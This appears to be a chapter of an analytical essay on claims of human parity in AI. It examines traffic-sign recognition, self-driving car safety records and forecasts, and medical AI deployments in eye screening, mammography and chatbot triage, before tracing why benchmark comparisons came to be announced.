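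A system that takes over a job should often be compared with a group of people working together, not with one person. If one postal sorter sends 3% of bank cards to the wrong tray and a second overlooks 3% of those mistakes, only 0.09% of cards are missorted, which meets the contract's limit. A machine that matches one sorter's accuracy can replace the first sorter, because the second will still catch most of its mistakes. But it can't replace both, because a machine checking its own trays is likely to misread the same envelopes the same way twice, leaving the error rate close to 3%.

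## Self-driving cars

The self-driving field has never agreed on a benchmark for whether a car matches human drivers. Speech researchers can reuse a recording as a test for years because a system's output doesn't change it, but other road users react to what a car does. If a system tested on a recorded journey brakes earlier than the human driver did, the van behind would have braked earlier too, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Developers therefore based their early claims on tests of single components and statistics from their own fleets, and the boldest statements were forecasts.

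### The traffic sign contest

In 2011, four years before the ImageNet claim, a neural network beat people at recognising German traffic signs. *Man vs. Computer*, by the contest's organisers, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes how they filmed about ten hours of daytime driving and cut out 51,840 pictures of 43 kinds of signs. The winning network correctly identified 99.46% of the 12,630 test pictures.

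The organisers measured human performance more carefully than most. They divided the test pictures among 32 people, who averaged 98.84% accuracy. They then tested eight people on 500 other pictures and had the best of them label the entire test set over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%, making about 99 errors. The network made about 68, a statistically significant difference.

*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) states that its method "outperforms humans by a factor of two" on a traffic sign recognition benchmark, which is true of the average person but not of the best one. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) called the winning result the first superhuman visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition.

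The network's task was much easier than reading signs from a moving car, because somebody had already found each sign and cropped the picture around it. The organisers had also left out rare signs, dropping any of the original 70 kinds for which they had filmed fewer than nine physical signs.

The best person's mistakes would also have mattered less on a road. All of them were on pictures no more than 45 pixels across, mostly of signs still some way off, which a driver could read a moment later. The network did worse on the closest signs, perhaps because of motion blur. More than 15% of its errors came from a single diamond-shaped sign whose yellow centre had almost vanished in overexposed frames. People have little trouble with that sign because no other has its shape.

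### Google's early statistics

Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009. In the first 140,000 miles, the only accident occurred when another driver hit a Google car waiting at a red light. Ackerman wrote in *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets*, perhaps jokingly, that this proved "conclusively that robots are safer drivers than humans". At the crash rate Kalra and Paddock used, an average American driver has about a three-in-four chance of covering that distance without a reported crash.

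Edge (2013), writing in *ELC*, reported that Google's self-driving cars had driven 400,000 miles in automated mode by February 2013, but described the project as far from finished. That October, project leader Chris Urmson made something close to a claim that the car matched human drivers. PBS NewsHour's *Data shows self-driving Google cars safer than its human-operated counterpart* (2013) quotes him as saying that the car drove "more smoothly and more safely than our trained professional drivers".

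Urmson's evidence was that the cars accelerated and braked less sharply when they drove themselves, and kept a safer distance from other vehicles. Both are sensible measures when crashes are too rare to compare, but a car can do well on both and still fail to recognise a fallen tree. Urmson didn't claim that the cars were ready for customers. Asked about bringing them to market, he said only that Google was thinking about different ways to do it.

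### Forecasts

In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that "next year for sure" more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road (Inverse, *Tesla Autonomy Day*). According to Fortune (2019), he said that every Tesla then in production already had the technology to drive itself and needed only a software update. He was therefore counting cars with suitable cameras and computers, and assuming that the software, the hardest part, would be ready within about a year.

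| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Google's successor company, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford never launched a driverless service, and its self-driving partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
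| November 2017 | General Motors: large-scale robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| April 2019 | Tesla: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

Deccan Chronicle noted that Tesla had been selling a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Ten years later, the version for private owners is called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and drivers still have to watch the road. Tesla has said that full autonomy depends on "reliability far in excess of human drivers", which is a much higher standard for deployment than matching human performance.

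These forecasts show that people who knew the technology well badly underestimated the work that remained. None of the forecasts relied on a test that a system had passed, so they are not examples of people being misled by a benchmark.

### Why driverless cars took so long

Rare situations were a large part of that work. The sign contest's organisers could leave out rare signs, but a car has to deal with whatever is on the road. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event, such as a mattress in the road or a loose horse on a roundabout, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It would then meet an unusual event about every 10,000 miles. In their first 1.3 million miles, Google's test cars would have met about 130 such events, of about 120 different kinds, and the engineers would never have seen the other 880 kinds. The cars would have driven well nearly all the time,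 but nobody could have said exactly which situations they still couldn't handle.

A car also has to predict what other people will do. A pedestrian at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a friend, and the only sign may be a glance over her shoulder. Other drivers are predicting what the car will do at the same time. A driver who wants to merge watches whether the car leaves a gap, and the car's best speed depends on whether that driver intends to take it. The car can't always wait until it is certain, because it might never get through a busy junction, but it will sometimes hit somebody if it assumes that everyone will give way.

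Developers reduced both problems by limiting the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is intended to work. Waymo opened its first driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide streets and little rain. A small domain contains fewer kinds of unusual event, and a company can learn its streets thoroughly. But each extension to a new city or type of road is a distribution shift, and good results in the old domain are only weak evidence about the new one. This is why people in Phoenix could hail a driverless car years before most Americans could, and why Musk's forecast for Teslas almost everywhere was much more ambitious than anything Waymo attempted.

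Safety drivers, who sit in test cars and take over when necessary, make it harder to judge a system's progress. Consumerist reported that Google told California regulators of 13 incidents in 14 months that would have ended in a collision if the test driver had not intervened. Crash counts exclude these incidents. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes per million miles that would each cause a crash, and safety drivers correct 98 of them. The fleet then has two crashes per million miles instead of the 100 it would have without safety drivers. Two per million miles is close to the average American driver's rate of reported crashes.

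Safety drivers also become less attentive as a system improves, because they have less to do. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

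Driverless services still rely on remote staff. Waymo's cars can contact an employee for help interpreting an unusual scene. Waymo says this assistance has helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry best practice. The company's crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of its cars and remote staff. That is fair for judging safety, because passengers get both, but it doesn't measure how much human labour a robotaxi saves.

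Remote assistance can also fail for many cars at once. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions around the city. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a confirmation request to a person, and that the outage had produced a backlog of these requests.

Cruise had removed its safety drivers before a rare crash ended its service. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. This made her injuries worse, although pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions.

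Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later fined the company $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

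### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now has enough driverless miles to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
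|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% figure means that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where people driving the same distance would have been in about 58. Because Waymo's cars had so few of these crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is right. Waymo counts a crash in this category only when a police report confirms the severity. If three more serious crashes were missing such reports, counting them would lower the reduction to 90%.

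The improvement varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 on the human benchmark. In front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169, perhaps because even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

#### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, and leave out freeways.

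The human benchmarks for Waymo's cars count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that knows only its own cars' mileage has to compare its crash rate with the second figure. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's cars with the first number would make human drivers look about 1.7 times as safe as they are.

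The researchers also correct for location, because dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones:

human benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

For example, human drivers might have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If residents do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human benchmark of five. If the fleet has four crashes per million miles, it looks worse than the residents' average but is safer than people driving the same mix of streets.

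Finally, the researchers raise the human rate of crashes causing any injury by almost half, because people never report an estimated 32% of these crashes to the police, while self-driving companies have to report all of theirs. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit every city, but even without the adjustment, Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The researchers don't adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

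#### Limits and objections

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. A taxi service probably does more of its driving at night than commuters do, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo. The comparison also provides no evidence about driving in snow, because none of the five cities gets much. The totals combine every version of the software since the service began, so readers can't tell from them whether the latest version is better or worse than average.

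The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober people or taxi drivers cover. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. This suggests that Waymo's newer cars explain very little of the difference.

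Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, when there is no one inside to injure. But airbags deploy even in an empty car, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82%.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, which it includes in its serious-injury figures. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, a figure that assumes no deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long objected that robotaxis have driven too few miles to support claims that they already save lives. He also argues that a good average doesn't excuse a car that drives dangerously in particular situations.

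Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, along with results covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The papers come mainly from Waymo's own researchers, but outsiders can check much of the work because the company publishes its mileage and identifies each crash by its federal report number. A large error in the human benchmark is possible, but the benchmark would have to overstate the human rate of injury crashes more than fivefold for Waymo's cars to be no safer than people on that measure. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crash less often than people on the surface streets of these five cities.

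Other companies' records are harder to judge. By November 2026, Tesla was running cars without a human supervisor in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, and cars with a supervisor in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its unsupervised cars had driven about 3.3 million miles by October. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average fewer than one serious-injury crash over that distance, so having no such crashes would be weak evidence of safety. In China, Baidu said in late 2025 that its driverless taxis were completing about 250,000 rides a week, but the number of rides doesn't measure how often they crash.

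### The freeway ban and the school buses

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 because its cars had been driving into closed work zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company described more than a dozen such entries to federal regulators in June. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July after a software update, according to KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

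The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it down. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers both driverless testing and paid rides, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, and its service on surface streets continues. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo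 on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before the state lets them return. The DMV has given no date for their return.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo also filed two recalls, which for its cars mean software changes. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic. That recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Most human drivers would remember that the officer was there. Waymo finished that update on 6 November.

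A separate federal inquiry concerns school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo announced a recall in December 2025 and said it had installed the fix on every affected car by mid-November. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after that. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to assess whether the fix was adequate.

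The freeway ban is consistent with Waymo's crash record because the human benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on those streets without being ready for freeways.

School buses stop on surface streets, so the limits of the benchmark can't explain the difference there. But the record includes only crashes, so a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone isn't included. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes either. The school bus violations are still serious, because whether a child is in the way is partly luck.

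These incidents also don't prove that Waymo's cars pass school buses more often than people do. Human drivers do it too, and 19 violations are hard to interpret without knowing how many buses the cars encountered and how often human drivers commit the same violation. Waymo makes the same point about raw crash totals, which rise as a fleet grows even if its driving improves. The repeated failures are more worrying than the count, because a fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars until engineers find a fix that works, whereas a person who gets a ticket for passing a school bus usually learns to stop for the next one.

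### Fewer crashes or equal competence

Crashing less than people is a different standard from being competent wherever people are competent. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on every kind of road. A self-driving system has 0.1 on ordinary roads, which make up 99% of its mileage, and 10 in work zones, which make up the other 1%. Its overall rate is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.2

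It has 80% fewer crashes than people and is ten times as dangerous to road workers.

The argument for judging a self-driving system by its crash rate is that crashes hurt people. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from the benchmark for human drivers. A regulator who had insisted on competence in every situation would have kept those cars off the road, and people would have done much of the driving instead. The number of crashes avoided is probably smaller, because some of the rides may have replaced a bus journey or a walk and the cars also drive empty. But injury crashes would increase only if Waymo's cars drove more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced. Waymo also cites a RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer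 ones.

One argument for requiring competence is that road workers and schoolchildren, unlike passengers, don't choose to be near a robotaxi, and they rely on every driver following the same rules. Fewer crashes at intersections don't protect a worker from a car that enters a closed lane. Another argument is that lapses in competence reveal faults sooner than crash statistics do. Serious crashes are so rare that a new fault may go unnoticed in the totals for millions of miles, while a car that enters a work zone reveals the fault before anyone is hurt.

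Taken literally, the competence standard is too strict. It would ban a car that prevented hundreds of injuries if the car couldn't understand a farmer waving it around a flock of sheep. The standard is much more reasonable if regulators apply it only within the car's operating domain and concentrate on situations where a mistake could kill somebody who is relying on the rules. A car that can't cope with snow can operate in Phoenix, and one that can't recognise a closed lane can stay off freeways, though it will still need to handle roadworks on city streets. School buses are harder to avoid, but a company could keep its cars away from bus routes at the start and end of the school day until it has a working fix.

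Waymo doesn't treat its crash record as sufficient for deployment either. It says that comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers measures the effect of cars already in service, and that it decides whether new software is "safe enough" through a separate review of possible hazards and test results. California's order similarly lets Waymo keep driving on surface streets, where its record is strong, but a low crash rate there isn't enough to return its cars to freeways.

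## Medical diagnosis and the rest of the job

The fifth assumption is that doing the tested task is the same as doing the job. A medical benchmark usually covers one task, a single judgement such as whether a photograph of an eye shows disease. That task is one step in a workflow in which a nurse takes the photograph, somebody reads it, somebody tells the patient, and a doctor treats the disease. A job, such as a radiologist's, includes many workflows and responsibility for what happens when one goes wrong.

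| Level | Example | Evidence that a system is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Deciding whether a retinal photograph shows disease | Accuracy on new images, against a fair human baseline |
| Workflow | Photographing, reading, reporting and treating | A trial comparing patients' results, waiting times and costs with and without the system |
| Job | Everything a radiologist does in a week | Records of how staff spend their time, and whether hospitals with the system need fewer of them |

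### Two parity claims

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a Google system to detect it, using 128,175 photographs that eye doctors had graded. They tested it on two other sets, the larger with 9,963 photographs from American screening sites. Eight ophthalmologists graded each photograph in that set, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. Google had invited the doctors who were most consistent when grading the same image twice, so this was a demanding human standard. But the doctors graded the photographs online and did not examine the patients.

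A screening test can miss disease or flag disease-free cases, so the researchers reported both sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that a test flags) and specificity (the share of disease-free cases that it clears). At one setting, the system had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%. At a more cautious setting, meant for screening, they were 97.5% and 93.4%. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* later described the 2016 model as performing "on par with eyecare doctors".

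These figures leave out 1,158 photographs, about 12% of the set, that the doctors had not found fully gradable. When the researchers put those back and asked the system to refer those patients too, it wrongly flagged 16% of the photographs that needed no referral, up from about 7%. Gulshan and colleagues wrote that the system could not replace a full eye examination, which also measures eyesight and eye pressure, and that further research was needed to establish whether it would work in a clinic or improve care.

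The second claim concerns CheXNet, the pneumonia detector that outscored the average of four radiologists in 2017. The radiologists, who worked at Stanford and had between 4 and 28 years of experience, read 420 frontal X-rays with no other information about the patients. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, and that a history of fever and cough would point a doctor towards pneumonia. The comparison was fair in that the system had no more information than the radiologists, but a hospital radiologist would normally have a side view and the patient's history.

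The researchers also had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. They scored CheXNet by its agreement with the four radiologists, and each radiologist by agreement with the other three and CheXNet. The scores therefore measure how well each reader matched other readings of the same image. The radiologists' low average of 0.387 suggests that they often disagreed, which is a reason to doubt that a hospital could use any of the scores to estimate how many pneumonia patients it would miss.

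### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand was a promising place for Google's AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, because it had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for review, which could take ten weeks. The system was meant to give a result in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics using the system over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

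The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had set it to reject images below a certain quality, and the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing images in which they saw no sign of disease.

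Clinics also had to upload each picture over the internet. This took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and sometimes the connection failed. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an on-the-spot referral could mean expense, lost time and a long journey.

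The system still matched specialists on the pictures it accepted, in the field as well as in the laboratory. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites in roughly the same period. For sight-threatening disease, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked every image. Its sensitivity was significantly higher, at 91.4% against 84.8%, and its specificity was almost identical.

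A system can do this and still leave a clinic worse off. Suppose a district screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 need treatment, and its hospital has 150 appointments. Specialists who read every photograph catch 85 of the 100 and wrongly refer 5% of the other 900, or 45 people. The hospital can see all 130 people referred.

A new system catches 91% of disease and makes the same share of false referrals, but it rejects 20% of photographs, and everyone with a rejected photograph is referred to the hospital. The hospital now has 309 referrals for 150 appointments. If it fills the appointments without knowing who is ill, it treats about 45 of the people who need treatment.

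| Who reads the photographs | People referred | Of these, need treatment | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists read all | 130 | 85 | 85 |
| System reads, hospital sees everyone it rejects | 309 | 93 | about 45 |
| System reads, specialists review what it rejects | 135 | 90 | 90 |

The last row uses the same system as the second and changes only what happens to rejected photographs. Google made much the same change in Thailand. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede writes that the team amended its protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs and the patient's records before any patient had to travel. Some photographs are too poor for even a specialist to read, and my figures for the last row are too optimistic if the rejected photographs include any of these.

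The same system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in southern India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, had American ophthalmologists regrade a random sample of 4,537 photographs. The system called 20.9% of them ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the doctors, and it rejected almost a third of those from people over 60. It caught 97.0% of severe cases. It graded the other four as moderate, but the clinics refer moderate cases too, so all four patients still got a referral. Here the workflow made the system's mistakes harmless, whereas in Thailand it had made a cautious setting expensive. (The sample included only photographs on which three graders could agree, which probably flatters the accuracy figures.)

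### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Radiology has grown since then. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in September 2025 that American residency programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Screening programmes still report a shortage of radiologists, as in the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists' use of AI has also grown. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48%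 of respondents were using it, up from 20% in 2018.

Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Some evidence supports this narrower claim. The European Society of Breast Imaging's *ESR Essentials* cites a review of studies in which radiologists and AI read the same mammograms. The AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation of cancers from healthy scans and 0.5 means guessing. The advantage disappeared when researchers compared the AI with the readings radiologists had originally made in real screening. Radiologists may read mammograms more accurately when a patient's care depends on the result.

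Reading images is also a smaller part of the job than the forecast implied. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. If AI cut reading time by 44%, and reading takes 36% of the week, it would save

0.36 × 0.44 ≈ 16%

of a radiologist's time. A hospital would need as many radiologists as before once its workload rose by 19%, which is quite possible if faster reading leads doctors to order more scans. Employment is therefore a poor measure of how well AI reads images. It is much better evidence against the inference from reading images to replacing the people who do it.

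### The Swedish mammography trial

The 44% comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. It sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. About 90% of scans went to one radiologist, so 100 women needed about 110 readings instead of 200.

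*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, Lancet, January 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. A system can't score well on this measure by agreeing with radiologists, because the measure includes cancers that both missed.

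| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the first row as a 12% reduction. That is the best estimate, but it rests on 82 cancers against 93, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did. So the trial gives good evidence that screening with AI and far fewer readings is about as safe as the old procedure, and weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

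Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% increase in detected cancers, and the published figures imply about 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and distinguishing the two requires longer follow-up.

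*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in ordinary practice in Germany also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women for further tests. The women were not randomly assigned, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, which changes little for patients, needs no new equipment in the examination room, and keeps at least one radiologist on every scan. MASAI tested a replacement for most second readings, so its success is not evidence that the first reading can be removed.

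### Chatbots and the public

A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom supplies the input, as the nurse with the camera does in eye screening. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

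When three chatbots were given the full text of a medical scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right response in 56.3%. The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the British public to work through the scenarios. People using one of the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

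Much of the loss occurred in conversation. People often left out details given in the written scenario. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but many people did not include it in their final answer. When a language model played the patient instead, the results were better but poorly predicted how real users would do. A developer who tests a medical chatbot on simulated patients could therefore miss the problem.

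The 94.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because someone with a bad headache mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital, and the chatbots got that wrong more than 40% of the time even with perfect information.

The participants were acting out somebody else's illness, and people may describe their own symptoms better, or worse if they are frightened. The chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. A current model may well ask for the missing details, which could close much of the gap. Establishing this would require repeating the experiment with new models and real users. A higher score on written scenarios would not be enough, since the older models had already reached 95% on them.

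A different workflow can help even with an old model. At 15 clinics in Kenya, Penda Health and OpenAI had GPT-4o check clinicians' notes during visits and warn them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without these warnings over 39,849 visits. Clinicians who received the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors. Trained staff had already examined the patient and decided what to write down, so the model didn't depend on a layperson knowing which details mattered. How patients said they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

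### Regulation or weak systems

Defenders of medical AI argue that the systems work and that regulation, liability and payment limit their use. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models* (2026), a review of retinopathy systems, lists approval and liability among the main barriers and notes that when a system misses a disease, it can be hard to say whether the hospital, developer or operator is responsible.

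American eye screening is a partial test of these barriers, because one company removed two of them early. In April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, a retinopathy system that works without a doctor reading the image. Its manufacturer accepts liability by contract, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Yet Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million patients that recorded only 3,440 uses of the billing code for AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023. Approval and liability cover were evidently not enough for wide use. Payment may still have been a barrier, if the fee didn't cover a camera and someone to operate it. The workflow may have been another. The retina specialist Jennifer Lim told The Hospitalist that "implementation is the rub of AI" after a trial in American primary care produced many unusable images.

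Thailand is a clearer case because Google already had the approval it needed there. The trouble came from dim rooms, slow internet connections and distant hospitals, which lighter regulation would not have fixed.

Regulation is also partly a response to weak systems. An Indian evaluation, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested several retinopathy systems and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.74% and specificities from 14.25% to 96.01%. A system with 14.25% specificity would refer about six of every seven people who didn't need a referral. Requiring local tests delays good systems but also keeps out bad ones, and buyers can't tell them apart without the tests.

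Researchers could separate these explanations by tracking the same software before and after a rule change. If an insurer starts paying for AI screening in one region a year before another, and use rises only in the region where it pays, then payment was the obstacle. If clinics with approval, payment and liability cover still switch the system off, the problem is the system or its fit with the clinic. Counting the patients who reach each step, from photograph to readable image to referral to treatment, would show which of the two it is.

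Some of the delay is simply time spent waiting for patient outcomes. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later. This was largely because the researchers had to wait two years after screening to learn which women had developed cancer, and a more accurate system would not have shortened that wait.

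## Why human parity gets announced

Researchers who reported parity often knew that it showed little about whether a system was ready for deployment, and many warned of this in their papers. They still compared their systems with people, and their employers and the press put that comparison first. This is largely because of how AI researchers compete, under a system that was originally meant to curb exaggerated claims.

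### A remedy for glamour

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter attacking research on speech recognition. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He objected mainly that researchers kept building elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything definite. Pierce had also chaired a committee that reported on machine translation in 1966. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, Liberman (2010) writes that the report and the letter halted most American research in both fields.

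Jelinek's group at IBM answered Pierce by comparing alternative methods on the same training and test material and having a computer score the results. If a change lowered the error rate, the team had learned something, however modest. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had research groups compete on the same task. This became known as the common-task method, in which a funder fixes the data and the scoring rule, and everyone tries to get the best score.

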